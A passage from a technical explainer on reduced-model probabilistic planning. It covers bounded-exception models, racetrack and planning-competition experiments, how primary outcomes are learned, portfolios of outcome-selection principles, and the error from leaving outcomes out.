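Replanning doesn't help this robot, because its only real decision comes before the first exception. On the three-block trip, however, replanning does correct a mistake. The k = 1 plan was to go slowly at first but fast after a slide. Under continual planning, the robot gets back onto the sidewalk while it computes a new plan with k = 1, and it goes slowly again. Its exact expected cost is 7.2, the best possible. With k = 0, it keeps driving fast however often it replans, and its expected cost is 9. Replanning can therefore improve decisions made after an exception, but the agent has already made the earlier ones with the same reduced model, and each new plan has the same limit on what it includes.

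Replanning also fails if the reduced model makes the goal unreachable, as it does in the air travel problem when k is too small. The agent then has no reason to set out, so resetting the counter later doesn't help.

V_cp leaves out planning time, as if the next plan were always ready when the agent needs it. Computing it also requires a plan for every pair in the reduced model, which for k above zero takes longer than solving the full problem by value iteration. Pineda and Zilberstein use it offline, to judge reduced models on problems small enough to solve. While acting, an agent computes only the partial plans it needs.

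### How many exceptions to plan for

The bound k affects how often the agent runs out of plan and also which actions it chooses. The first effect is easy to estimate. If a plan has n steps and each has an independent chance p of an exception, the probability of more than k exceptions is

1 − Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With 20 steps and p = 0.05, the agent meets one exception per trip on average. More than k exceptions occur with probability 0.64 for k = 0, 0.26 for k = 1, 0.08 for k = 2 and 0.02 for k = 3. These are the chances that an agent with a single plan reaches a state for which it has no action. Raising k from 0 to 2 removes most of these cases, and raising it to 3 lowers the probability by only another 6 percentage points.

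The continual planner starts replanning one exception earlier, when the counter reaches zero. It therefore has to replan during the trip with probability 0.64 for k = 1, 0.26 for k = 2 and 0.08 for k = 3. The agent has to stop only if the planner takes longer than one action to finish, and the harm depends on where it stops. A delivery robot that pauses in front of a closed door loses a little time. The street, however, is one of the states that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein regard as unsafe for replanning, and there even a small chance of being left without a plan may be too large.

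The number of primary outcomes affects the formula through p, the total probability of the outcomes the modeler labeled exceptional. If a step can go wrong in two ways, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.02, making the more common one primary lowers p from 0.05 to 0.02. The chance of more than one exception in 20 steps then falls from 0.26 to 0.06. Judging by the earlier sequence counts, however, adding a primary outcome may take more computing time than increasing k.

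The formula doesn't measure the quality of the agent's choices. For the robot near the street, that quality depended on k being large enough for the model to include the harm. If a modeler knows what the serious harms are, the number of exceptions needed to reach them sets a lower limit for k, and the formula shows whether a larger value is worth the extra planning time. Pineda and Zilberstein measured how fast planning time grows with k and how much the plans improve.

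### The racetrack experiments

The test problem is a race car on a grid. The car's state is its position and its speed in two directions. On each move, the driver can change the speed in each direction by at most one unit, which gives nine actions. The car may slip, which leaves its speed unchanged, or the acceleration may come out wrong in one of the two directions. The aim is to reach the finish in as few moves as possible.

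In one experiment Pineda and Zilberstein asked how good a model with k = 0 can be. To limit the number of models, they sorted the nine actions into three groups and used the same primary outcomes for every action in a group. The groups depended on whether the driver accelerates in both directions, in one or in neither. They then compared the best model with one primary outcome per action and the best with two, judged by V_cp. The table gives the increase in expected cost over the optimal policy for the full model. It also includes the all-outcomes determinization, whose cost they estimated from 1,000 simulated races.

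| Track | States | Best one-outcome model | Best two-outcome model | All-outcomes determinization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 239 | 9% | 5% | 127% |
| Medium | 2,219 | 28% | 7% | 119% |
| Large | 24,587 | 49% | 12% | 103% |

These are the best results any choice of outcomes could give within the three groups. A modeler who picked a determinization by a rule of thumb could do worse than 49% on the large track. Adding a second primary outcome recovers most of the loss on the two larger tracks, although neither model plans for any exceptions. All-outcomes determinization does badly because its planner can choose accidental acceleration as an outcome, so it may plan a whole race without ever pressing the accelerator.

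A larger experiment varied k. The track has 34,897 states and three possible finishing points, and the car slips with probability 0.1 and accelerates wrongly with probability 0.05. A greedy learning procedure selected the primary outcomes on a smaller track with 1,367 states. With one outcome per action, it chose the most likely one. LAO\* solved both the full model and the reduced ones. The table gives the exact expected cost of each one-outcome model and the average total planning time, including replanning, over 500 simulated races.

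| Model | Goal 1: cost | Goal 1: time | Goal 2: cost | Goal 2: time | Goal 3: cost | Goal 3: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.03 | 7,610 | 14.96 | 8,244 | 20.00 | 6,813 |
| k = 0 | 19.16 | 1 | 20.14 | 1 | 23.83 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 16.42 | 26 | 15.51 | 136 | 20.69 | 126 |
| k = 2 | 16.19 | 495 | 15.12 | 1,309 | 20.30 | 1,723 |
| k = 3 | 16.10 | 3,640 | 15.03 | 4,871 | 20.15 | 8,093 |

Neither the published table nor the version in Pineda's dissertation gives a unit for the times, but they are almost certainly in milliseconds. Pineda and Zilberstein's 2014 paper on reduced models has a similar table, in milliseconds, for a track of almost the same size. There, LAO\* took between 3,521 and 4,852 milliseconds to solve the full model. If the later table also uses milliseconds, its full model took about seven or eight seconds to solve. The ratios between the rows don't depend on the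 unit.

Ignoring exceptions here gives plans whose cost is 19% to 35% above optimal. Planning for one exception (k = 1) brings the cost to within 4% of optimal on all three goals, in less than 2% of the full model's planning time. Each further exception improves the plan less and adds more planning time. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 improves the cost by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points but multiplies planning time by 10 to 19. With k = 3 the plan is within 1% of optimal, but planning takes about half as long as with the full model on the first two goals. On the third it takes longer than with the full model, because the extra copies of each state for different counter values outweigh the savings.

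The binomial formula would suggest planning for more than one exception. If each of 16 moves had a 15% chance of an exception, about 70% of races would contain more than one. The true share is somewhat lower, because a slip changes nothing when the driver is holding the speed steady, but a second exception is still common. Plans with k = 1 do well anyway because the car replans after each exception. Pineda and colleagues also found in 2013 that planning for a bounded number of faults and replanning along the way gave near-optimal results even when the faults exceeded the bound.

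The racetrack probably suits this approach well. In the version Pineda and Zilberstein use in their work on concurrent planning, a car that hits a wall stops there, and its next move costs more. A single bad outcome can cause that crash, so a model with k = 1 includes it, and the damage is small and temporary. The track has no equivalent of the street in the robot problem, where the serious cost lies two exceptions away and is a thousand times that of an ordinary move. The finding that one exception is enough should carry over to problems where mistakes do immediate damage and the agent can recover. I would not expect it to hold for other problems without a separate test.

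Pineda and Zilberstein ran the same test with a two-outcome model, and the second outcome helped much less than on the earlier tracks. The learning procedure had added only a slip while accelerating in one direction, so most actions kept a single primary outcome. With k = 0, the added outcome lowered the expected cost from 19.16 to 18.35 on the first goal and from 20.14 to 19.28 on the second, but raised it from 23.83 to 24.09 on the third. With k = 1, the two-outcome model was slightly better on every goal, but planning took 1.1 to 4.6 times as long. With k = 2, it was worse on every goal by less than half a percent. A more accurate model can produce a worse plan because the outcomes still missing may distort the comparison between actions more than before.

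These planning times assume that the car can wait until planning finishes. In a further test on the same track, Pineda and Zilberstein gave the anytime algorithm a fixed time per action, from 0.05 to 6.4 seconds, and averaged the cost over 10,000 simulated races. They used LRTDP, which gives better results than LAO\* when interrupted. Up to 200 milliseconds per action, the one-outcome model with k = 1 did significantly better than every other model. From 800 milliseconds, the one-outcome model with k = 2 and the two-outcome model with k = 1 matched it. The full model needed at least 3.2 seconds per action to match them. The models with k = 0 gained nothing from extra time, since the planner solves them almost at once.

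One variant avoids choosing k in advance. LRTDP labels a state as solved when its estimated cost has settled. Once the current state is labelled solved for one value of the exception counter, the variant spends the remaining time on the next higher value, and the agent follows the plan for the highest value solved so far. The variant did no better than the models with a fixed k, but Pineda and Zilberstein recommend it where a good value of k is hard to guess.

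A single measure can also combine driving time and planning time, by adding a fixed amount to the execution cost for each moment the agent stands still to plan. Pineda and Zilberstein used this measure in 2014 on a track with 34,991 states, where each move takes one second. On all three goals, the one-outcome model with k = 1 came within 4% of a lower bound that ignores planning time. Solving the full model before driving gave a total at least 19% above the bound, as did the two-outcome model with k = 0. Determinization was at least 30% above it. Part of the excess for k = 0 came from stopping the car before each replanning.

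Planning during execution also makes the full model more competitive. Pineda and Zilberstein's concurrent planning experiments used a track with about 78,000 states, on which the lowest-cost move takes 250 milliseconds. In units of that move, computing an optimal plan with LAO\* and then driving had a total cost of 99.2, of which 41.8 was waiting. Determinization with replanning had a total cost of 79.4, nearly all of it from driving. Running LAO\* on the full model while the car moved had a total cost of 63.2, about 10% above the 57.4 that an optimal driver would need with no planning time. A reduced model therefore has to beat a planner that works on the full model during the drive, not only one that makes the car wait before driving.

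## Learning which outcomes to keep for a whole domain

On the racetrack, keeping each action's most likely outcome worked well once the planner also allowed for one exception. In other domains, the result depends almost entirely on which outcomes the modeler makes primary. Triangle-tireworld, a test problem from Little and Thiebaux, is an example. A car drives between locations on a triangular road network, and each move may give it a flat tire. Only some locations have a spare, and a car with a flat tire and no spare is in a dead end. Only one route to the goal has a spare at every stop, and it is not the shortest.

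A move has two outcomes, so there are two determinizations. In one, every move causes a flat tire, and in the other no move does. In their 2019 article, Pineda and Zilberstein tested both on ten instances of the problem, with up to 50 attempts at each instance and a limit of 20 minutes. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

| Instance | Every move causes a flat | No move causes a flat |
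|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 4 |
| 4 to 9 | 50 each | 0 each |
| 10 | 28 | 0 |

With the pessimistic model, the planner fell short only on the last instance, where it ran out of time. This model assumes that every move causes a flat, so a car that stops anywhere without a spare gets stuck, and the only plan that reaches the goal in the model is the route with spares throughout. When the real car's tire survives a move, replanning with the same model gives the same route. With the optimistic model, there is no reason to take this longer route, so the planner sends the car along a short one. Each move to a place without a spare is then another chance to get stuck, and larger instances have more of these moves.

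The article gives a 60% chance of a flat tire in one passage and a 60% chance of no flat tire in another, so the counts don't show whether the better model kept the more likely outcome or the less likely one.

Treating a flat tire as certain works here because the routes differ in what happens after a flat, and the model keeps that difference. For the robot near the street, the important difference is how often each speed causes a slip, which a determinization discards.

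### Why "keep the worst outcome" fails as a rule

Pineda and Zilberstein warn that always keeping the worst outcome of each action, as the tire results might suggest, would do badly on the racetrack. If a slip counts as the worst result of accelerating, accelerating never changes the car's speed in the model, so a car standing at the start can't drive off by accelerating. Keeping the worst outcomes would also make the goal unreachable in the air travel problem, and the robot would still go FAST.

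The rule also assumes that an action has the same worst outcome in every state. A flat tire ends the trip only where there is no spare, but a label attached to the action is the same everywhere.

Pineda and Zilberstein conclude that no rule of thumb works everywhere and that a modeler should choose primary outcomes by the cost of the plans they lead to. Their two methods both search for good labels on a small instance of a domain and reuse them on larger ones. The labels can be reused because they belong to whole families of actions, such as "move", which all instances share.

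### Removing outcomes one at a time

The first method is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever single step looks best at the moment. It produced the primary outcomes for the racetrack experiments. It looks for a set of primary outcomes that makes V_cp, the exact expected cost of acting and replanning in the full model, as low as possible. The steps are:

1. Make every outcome primary, which gives the full model, and compute its V_cp.
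2. For each outcome still in the model, build the model without it. Reject this model if any of its states has no way to reach the goal.
3. Compute V_cp for each remaining candidate, and delete the outcome whose removal gives the lowest value.
4. Repeat until every action has at most l primary outcomes and the cost exceeds that of the full model by more than a set tolerance, or until no further removal is possible.

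The method has to reject models with dead ends because V_cp is infinite for them. To test for dead ends, it adds an artificial state that leads to every other state, and links every goal back to it. The agent can then get from any state to any other exactly when every state can reach a goal. A standard graph algorithm checks this quickly by testing whether the states form a single strongly connected component.

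This test protects the outcomes that let the agent make progress, such as the rare successful step in air travel. It doesn't protect harmful outcomes such as a slip or a fall, because deleting them leaves the goal at least as easy to reach, and only V_cp can keep them in the model.

The test also limits the method to problems whose full model has no dead ends. Triangle-tireworld has dead ends, so every candidate would fail and the method would return the full model unchanged. Adding a "give up" action avoids this, but then every state can reach a goal and the test never rejects a candidate.

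### Why the greedy method has no guarantee

Greedy methods come with good guarantees when the quantity they maximize is submodular, which is a formal version of diminishing returns. A function f on sets is submodular if, whenever A is a subset of B and e is an item outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

In words, adding an item to a set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. Here the items are primary outcomes and f is −V_cp, so a higher f means a lower cost.

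Pineda and Zilberstein show with a small example that −V_cp is not submodular. The agent chooses between two actions, each of which costs 1. After action A, the remaining cost is 100 with probability 0.1 (outcome A1) or 10 with probability 0.9 (outcome A2). After action B, it is 95 (outcome B1) or 5 (outcome B2), each with probability 0.5. The true expected costs are

- A: 1 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 20
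- B: 1 + 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 5 = 51

The article prints 19 for A, apparently because it leaves out the cost of the action itself. With k = 0, four sets of primary outcomes give these results:

| Primary outcomes | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Planner's choice | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B2 | 101 | 6 | B | 51 |
| A1, A2, B2 | 20 | 6 | B | 51 |
| A1, B1, B2 | 101 | 51 | B | 51 |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 20 | 51 | A | 20 |

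Adding A2 to the smallest set, {A1, B2}, does not lower the cost, because the planner still estimates that B costs only 6. Adding A2 to the larger set {A1, B1, B2} lowers the cost by 31. The larger set gains more from the same addition, so the function is not submodular.

The robot example shows why this matters when harm lies several steps away. Suppose a method starts from the model in which nothing goes wrong and adds outcomes one at a time. Adding the slip on FAST raises the estimate for FAST from 1 to 1.1, well below the 3 for SLOW. Adding the fall on RETURN instead leaves the estimate for FAST at 1, because the robot never reaches the edge in that model. Only adding both raises the estimate to 11.1 and changes the choice. A method that looks for the single most useful addition would find none and stop.

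Starting from the full model avoids this problem. Pineda and Zilberstein gave a different reason for it in 2014. They noted that an empty set of primary outcomes makes the goal unreachable, so the cost is undefined at the start.

Without submodularity, the greedy method has no known guarantee, but it can still do well. In the example with A and B, it can delete A1 and B2 without any loss. The planner then estimates 11 for A and 96 for B and correctly chooses A. For the robot, three of the six first deletions leave the true cost at 5.02, and the other three raise it to 11.1. The method ends with the one determinization that leads to SLOW whichever of the three harmless deletions it makes first, and the cost stays at 5.02 throughout.

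The final model is as wrong as any other determinization about how often the robot slips. But the method chose it using the true probabilities, which enter through V_cp. If SLOW were the more dangerous speed, the same method would have found a model that leads to FAST.

### Trying every determinization

The second method, LEARNING-DET, replaces the greedy search with an exhaustive one. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) introduced it in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*. For every determinization of the domain, it uses a small problem instance with the true probabilities to simulate an agent that plans with that determinization and replans when necessary. From these simulations it estimates the agent's chance of reaching the goal and its average cost. Among the determinizations with the highest chance of success, it picks the one with the lowest average cost.

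A determinization can make the goal unreachable, so the method caps the cost of every state, at 500 in the experiments. The cap affects the agent's choices within each simulation, but the final ranking puts success ahead of cost.

The number of candidates is the product of the numbers of outcomes. Five actions with two outcomes each give 32 determinizations, and ten give 1,024. The greedy method would need at most 110 evaluations for ten such actions. With only three, as for the robot, it needs 12, more than the eight determinizations that exist. The eight are:

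| FAST | SLOW | RETURN | Estimate for FAST | Estimate for SLOW | Choice | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrives | arrives | succeeds | 1 | 3 | FAST | 11.1 |
| arrives | arrives | falls | 1 | 3 | FAST | 11.1 |
| arrives | slips | succeeds | 1 | 4 | FAST | 11.1 |
| arrives | slips | falls | 1 | 1,004 | FAST | 11.1 |
| slips | arrives | succeeds | 2 | 3 | FAST | 11.1 |
| slips | arrives | falls | 1,002 | 3 | SLOW | 5.02 |
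| slips | slips | succeeds | 2 | 4 | FAST | 11.1 |
| slips | slips | falls | 1,002 | 1,004 | FAST | 11.1 |

The robot always reaches the goal, so the method chooses by average cost, and with accurate estimates it picks the sixth row. But its estimates come from simulation, and a robot that goes FAST ends up in the street on only one trip in a hundred. If the method simulated 50 trips for each row, there would be about a 60% chance, for each of the seven FAST rows, that none of its trips included a fall. Such a row would appear to have a much lower average cost than SLOW, and one is enough to make the method choose wrongly. The greedy method doesn't have this problem, because it computes V_cp exactly.

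### FF-LAO\*

Brute force is practical only if the agent can plan quickly with each candidate. To speed up planning, Pineda and Zilberstein used FF-LAO\*, which calls FF on every state whose exception counter is zero. FF-LAO\* stores the action and remaining cost for every state along the plan FF returns, and the rest of the search treats these states as end points with known costs. If FF finds no plan, FF-LAO\* gives the state an infinite cost, or the cap if there is one, and the search looks for a route that avoids it.

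With k = 0, the counter is zero in the start state, so FF does all the planning and FF-LAO\* is essentially FF-Replan with a chosen determinization.

Pineda and Zilberstein prove that FF-LAO\* finds a policy certain to reach the goal in the reduced model, if one exists and the search starts from an optimistic estimate. The experiments started from FF's own estimates, which can be too high, so the proof doesn't cover them. It also guarantees nothing about the full model. Schmalz says in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that current replanning methods in general can't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal. His planner CoGNeRe uses techniques from operations research to provide such guarantees.

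### The 2008 competition problems

To test the brute-force method, Pineda and Zilberstein took the first ten problems from each of four domains in the 2008 planning competition. Their software couldn't read the other domains. The method learned a determinization from the first problem of each domain, with k = 0, and FF-LAO\* then used it on all ten. Learning and solving that first problem took about two minutes at most. These are the outcomes it kept:

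| Domain | Outcomes kept | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle-tireworld | Every move causes a flat tire | 0.5 |
| Exploding blocks | A block put on the table detonates; a block put on another block does not | 0.4; 0.9 |
| Blocksworld | Picking up a block and putting a tower on a block fail; the other three uncertain actions succeed | 0.25, 0.9; 0.75, 0.75, 0.1 |
| Air travel | All five uncertain steps succeed | 0.5, 0.25, 1/25, 1/15, 1/7 |

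No simple rule produces all four rows. The method chose the harmful outcome for tires and the successful one for air travel, even where success has a probability of 1/25. Ignoring failure does little harm in air travel, where a failed step only has to be tried again. But the model treats a step that takes 25 attempts on average the same as one that takes two, which could lead to slow journeys. The benchmark wouldn't show this because it counts successful trips, not how long they take.

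Each planner had 20 minutes to make 50 attempts at each problem. The experiments compared FF-LAO\* with the most-likely-outcome and all-outcomes versions of FF-Replan, Trevizan and Veloso's short-sighted planner SSiPP, and RFF, which won the 2008 competition. RFF joins many determinized plans until the chance of leaving the states they cover falls below a threshold.

All the planners solved every blocksworld attempt, so that domain doesn't show which choice of outcomes is better. With k = 0, FF-LAO\* succeeded on every attempt in triangle-tireworld and air travel. The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan also succeeded on every attempt in triangle-tireworld, but this was partly luck, since both outcomes have probability 0.5 and the result depended on how the program broke the tie. It failed almost every time in air travel, for the same reason as in 2004. The all-outcomes version succeeded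 on every attempt in air travel but did badly in triangle-tireworld. Learning therefore didn't beat the better version of FF-Replan in either domain, but it picked a good model in both, which neither version of FF-Replan did.

Exploding blocks was much harder. A block may detonate when the agent puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. The totals below are out of 500 attempts.

| Planner | Successful attempts |
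|---|---|
| FF-LAO\*, k = 3 | 252 |
| SSiPP | 250 |
| FF-LAO\*, k = 1 | 214 |
| FF-Replan, all outcomes | 200 |
| FF-Replan, most likely outcomes | 187 |
| RFF | 187 |
| FF-LAO\*, k = 0 | at most 150 |

The last figure follows from Pineda and Zilberstein's remark that only three of the ten problems had any success at k = 0. So although the learned determinization was the best choice on the first problem, on its own it did worse over the whole set than keeping the most likely outcomes, which in this domain means ignoring detonations.

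The learned labels probably explain part of this. If every block detonates when it touches the table, the first one destroys the table in the model, and any problem that needs the table again may have no solution. The rarer danger, a 0.1 chance of detonation when a block is put on another block, is an exception, so stacking blocks looks safe at k = 0. Raising k restores this danger at its true probability. But putting a block safely on the table, which happens 60% of the time, also counts as an exception. Safe placements and detonations on other blocks therefore count toward the same limit, which may be why the planner needed k = 3 to do well.

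Allowing exceptions clearly helped, raising the score from at most 150 to 214 and then 252. Pineda and Zilberstein didn't test whether learning helped here, which would have required running FF-LAO\* at k = 3 with the most likely outcomes as primary. They tried k from 0 to 3 on the test problems and reported the best result, while SSiPP and RFF used settings that their developers' earlier analysis had suggested. The difference of two attempts between FF-LAO\* and SSiPP is too small to mean anything. The best k was the largest they tried, so a higher one might do better.

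Pineda and Zilberstein also compared their results with the published scores of FF-H+, a planner that samples many possible futures and solves each with FF. Out of 1,200 attempts, FF-LAO\* succeeded on 1,078 with 20 minutes per problem, and FF-H+ succeeded on at most 1,084 with 30 minutes per problem. They couldn't obtain the FF-H+ program, and Pineda's dissertation calls the comparison only suggestive.

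### Do small instances resemble large ones?

Both methods assume that labels that work on a small instance also work on a large one. In 2014 Pineda and Zilberstein called this a strong assumption but said it seemed to work in practice. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy are more doubtful in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, where they point out that it is hard to find one outcome selection principle (a rule for which outcomes a reduced model keeps) that works well on every instance of a domain.

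The evidence is mixed. Triangle-tireworld fits the assumption best, because the trap is the same at every size. Even on the smallest instance, the optimistic model failed on 20 of 50 attempts, enough to reveal the problem. In exploding blocks, however, the first instance was misleading.

The racetrack falls in between. On the small training track, determinization was within the greedy method's tolerance. On the large track, it cost at least 19% more than the optimal policy. Whether the small track was misleading depends on the tolerance. Pineda and Zilberstein set it to 1.05, which allows a 105% increase in cost under their formula, but they may have meant 5%. If they meant 5%, the loss was far larger on the large track than on the small one. If they meant 105%, the method would have accepted almost any model.

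With k = 0 on the large track, the two-outcome model from the same training run had a cost 14% to 29% above optimal. In 2014, Pineda and Zilberstein searched for the best two-outcome model directly on a track of almost the same size, and for each goal they found one within 7% of optimal. Only part of the gap comes from poor transfer. Because determinization was within the tolerance, the greedy method kept deleting outcomes, and the two-outcome model was the last one before every action had a single outcome.

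In these cases the small instance contained the relevant difficulty. Neither method can learn to avoid a difficulty that the small instance lacks. Suppose the robot trains on a sidewalk beside a lawn instead of a street, so that getting back after a fall costs 2 instead of 1,000. FAST then has an expected cost of 1.12 and SLOW 3.02. The same seven determinizations lead to FAST. The eighth, the only one that is safe beside the street, has the highest expected cost, so both methods reject it. When the robot later works beside a street, it goes FAST, at an expected cost of 11.1 instead of 5.02.

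More simulations on the lawn would only increase the methods' confidence in the wrong answer. Including a street in the training instance helps only if the harm there is severe enough. If the cost of getting out of that street is less than 240, FAST is the better choice there, and the methods learn that.

The usual way to choose training instances doesn't address this. Pineda and Zilberstein took the first competition problem because the problems are ordered by difficulty. For other domains, they suggest estimating an instance's size from its description, or generating small instances automatically, which they leave for later work. An instance's size doesn't show which dangers it contains. A modeler who knows the serious harms in a domain could instead build small training instances that include each one with a realistic cost.

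Even a good training set can't make one set of labels right everywhere. The determinization learned beside the street also makes the robot go slowly beside the lawn, at 3.02 instead of 1.12. A single route may pass both, and labels attached to an action must stay the same along the whole route. In 2017, Pineda and Zilberstein proposed letting the choice of determinization depend on features of the state, but left this to future work.

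## Choosing a different simplification for each state

When the robot's route runs beside a lawn and then beside a street, the best plan is to go fast past the first and slowly past the second, at an expected cost of 1.12 + 5.02 = 6.14. None of the eight determinizations produces this plan. Seven send the robot fast past both places, at an expected cost of 12.22, and the other sends it slowly past both, at 8.04.

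Planning with the full model would give the right plan, but it would take as much effort for the lawn as for the street. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot moving through a building. A simple model may work well in an uncluttered area, while a narrow corridor may need a more detailed model or even the full one.

Choosing a simplification for each state could reduce the number of outcome sequences a planner has to consider. Suppose a route has 15 steps through an open hall and 5 through a corridor, and every action has two outcomes. Of the 1,351 sequences with at most three exceptions, 1,325 include at least one exception in the hall, where little can go wrong. If the planner keeps both outcomes in the corridor and only one in the hall, 32 sequences remain, and they cover every combination of outcomes in the corridor.

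In exchange for this saving, the robot often has to replan in the hall. If each step there has a 10% chance of an unplanned outcome, the robot meets at least one on 79% of its trips. Replanning in an open hall causes a short pause, and each new plan still models the corridor in full detail.

### Portfolios and model selectors

Saisubramanian and colleagues turn this idea into a general framework. An outcome selection principle is a rule that determines, for an action in a state, how many outcomes the reduced model keeps and which ones. Examples include keeping only the most likely outcome and keeping all of them. The principle also sets the probabilities of the outcomes it keeps, which Saisubramanian and colleagues do by rescaling them to sum to one.

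A portfolio is a finite set of at least two principles, Z = {ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₙ}. A model selector, Φ, assigns one of them to every pair of a state and an action. The reduced model then takes its probabilities from whichever principle the selector assigned:

T′(s, a, s′) = T_Φ(s, a)(s, a, s′)

The right-hand side is the probability of reaching s′ under the principle Φ(s, a). Because Φ depends on the state, an action can keep only its most likely outcome in one state and two outcomes in another.

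A portfolio of two principles is enough for the lawn and the street. The selector assigns "keep the safe arrival" beside the lawn and "keep everything" beside the street. The planner then compares 1 with 3 on the lawn and chooses FAST, and compares 11.1 with 5.02 on the street and chooses SLOW. Together, these two choices form the best plan.

Earlier reduced models correspond to a selector that returns the same principle in every state. The M(l, k) models of Pineda and Zilberstein also fit the framework if the state includes the exception counter, but their selector's choice depends on how many exceptions have already occurred, not on the robot's location.

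A portfolio produces another SSP, which the usual algorithms can solve, only if the selector leaves a way to reach the goal. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that a portfolio always produces an SSP, but in the air travel problem, keeping only the most likely outcome in every state leaves no way to reach the goal.

### Keeping one outcome or all of them

The simplest interesting portfolio is the 0/1 reduced model. For each action in each state, the selector keeps either one outcome, which ignores the uncertainty (0), or all outcomes, which models it fully (1). Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that if some policy in the original problem is certain to reach the goal, some 0/1 model also has such a policy.

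The proof is short because the full model is itself a 0/1 model. A smaller one usually exists too. Given a policy that is certain to reach the goal, the smaller model keeps all outcomes of the actions the policy uses in the states it can reach, and one outcome for every other state-action pair. The policy behaves the same in this model as in the original.

But the planner may not choose that policy. Suppose the climber's 0/1 model keeps all outcomes of calling for help and only the safe outcome of climbing down. Calling for help still reaches the goal with certainty, but climbing down now looks just as safe, and the planner picks it if its expected cost is lower. The guarantee is that a good policy exists in the reduced model, but the agent follows the policy with the lowest expected cost in that model. So the model also needs detail on actions that the agent should avoid but that would otherwise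 look attractive.

The same is true of the robot beside the street, whose three uncertain actions give eight 0/1 models when each can use either the "most likely outcome" or the "all outcomes" principle.

| Actions with all outcomes | Estimate for FAST | Estimate for SLOW | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | FAST |
| FAST | 1.1 | 3 | FAST |
| SLOW | 1 | 3.02 | FAST |
| RETURN | 1 | 3 | FAST |
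| FAST, SLOW | 1.1 | 3.02 | FAST |
| SLOW, RETURN | 1 | 5.02 | FAST |
| FAST, RETURN | 11.1 | 3 | SLOW |
| all three | 11.1 | 5.02 | SLOW |

Only the last two models make the robot choose the right speed, and both include full detail on FAST, the action it should not take. If the model includes detail only on SLOW and RETURN, it covers everything that can happen under the best policy, but the robot still drives fast.

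Planning with detail on only FAST and RETURN leads to the correct choice, SLOW, but leaves out the possibility that SLOW slips. On 2% of trips the robot does slip and reaches the edge, where its finished plan has no action. The model therefore needs detail on FAST so that the robot chooses well, and also on SLOW so that the plan covers what to do after a slip.

### Why finding the best selector can take longer than planning

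A problem with 100 states, four actions and two principles has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible selectors, a number with more than 120 digits, so trying them all is impossible. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein say that the number of combinations makes devising an efficient selector harder than solving the reduced model it produces.

They also give an upper limit on the work for a 0/1 model. The portfolio may contain many principles, but different ones often keep the same outcome. An action in one state can lead to at most |S| different next states, where |S| is the number of states, so a 0/1 model can treat it in at most |S| + 1 ways, by keeping one of those outcomes or all of them. With |A| actions in each state and at most τ units of time to evaluate each option, the total is at most |S| × |A| × (|S| + 1) × τ, or O(|A||S|²τ). This limit does not depend on the size of the portfolio. If the model may keep any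 subset of outcomes, the number of options for each action grows exponentially with the number of states.

This limit assumes that the selector can evaluate each state and action separately. In the table above, however, the choice is corrected only when detail is added to both FAST and RETURN, so a selector that evaluated them one at a time would reject both.

The time τ can also be large. Evaluating one option may take longer than solving the full problem directly if it requires building the reduced model, solving it and computing how well its plan performs in the full model. An exact search for the best selector saves no time unless many later problems can use the result. A practical selector needs a quick way to estimate which omitted outcomes matter.

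### The error from leaving out one outcome

How much an omitted outcome matters can be worked out from the Bellman equation. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so that V(s) is the smallest Q(s, a). Suppose the reduced model leaves out one outcome with probability p that leads to a state of value V_out, and let V_kept be the average value of the states that the other outcomes lead to, weighted by their rescaled probabilities. The true cost and the reduced model's estimate are

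- Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + (1 − p) · V_kept + p · V_out
- Q′(s, a) = C(s, a) + V_kept

Subtracting gives the one-step error:

Q(s, a) − Q′(s, a) = p · (V_out − V_kept)

The error is the outcome's probability times its extra cost compared with the outcomes the model keeps. If the model leaves out several outcomes, p is their total probability and V_out is their weighted average value, so a bad outcome and an unusually good one can cancel each other out.

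The robot's value, or remaining cost, is 0 at the goal, 101 at the edge and 1,000 in the street. The last row of the table includes a gate that sticks 30% of the time, and sticking adds one unit of cost.

| Outcome left out | Probability | Extra cost | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on RETURN | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Slip on FAST | 0.1 | 101 | 10.1 |
| Slip on SLOW | 0.02 | 101 | 2.02 |
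| Gate sticks | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Ranking by probability puts the gate first and ties the fall with the slip on FAST, while ranking by the product puts the fall far ahead and the gate last. A rule that keeps the most likely outcomes would keep the gate and might drop the slip on SLOW, although that slip causes an error almost seven times as large.

A large error doesn't affect the choice of action if it is the same for every action. With both slips left out, the planner estimates that SLOW costs 2 more than FAST. But the error for FAST is 8.08 larger than the error for SLOW (10.1 − 2.02), which is more than 2, so the planner chooses FAST when SLOW is better. If SLOW cost 12 instead of 3, the same errors would leave the choice correct, because FAST would be better in the full model too.

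Errors also add up over a trip. For a fixed plan, the gap between its true expected cost and the reduced model's estimate is the sum over all states of

(expected visits to the state in the reduced model) × (one-step error of the plan's action there),

where the values in each one-step error are the true costs of following that plan. On the three-block trip, leaving out a slide at high speed causes an error of 0.1 × 20 = 2 on each block. The robot visits three blocks, so the model underestimates the plan by 6, which is the difference between its estimate of 3 and the true 9. If the robot beside the street keeps the slip on FAST but not the fall, it visits the edge 0.1 times on average and the gap is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

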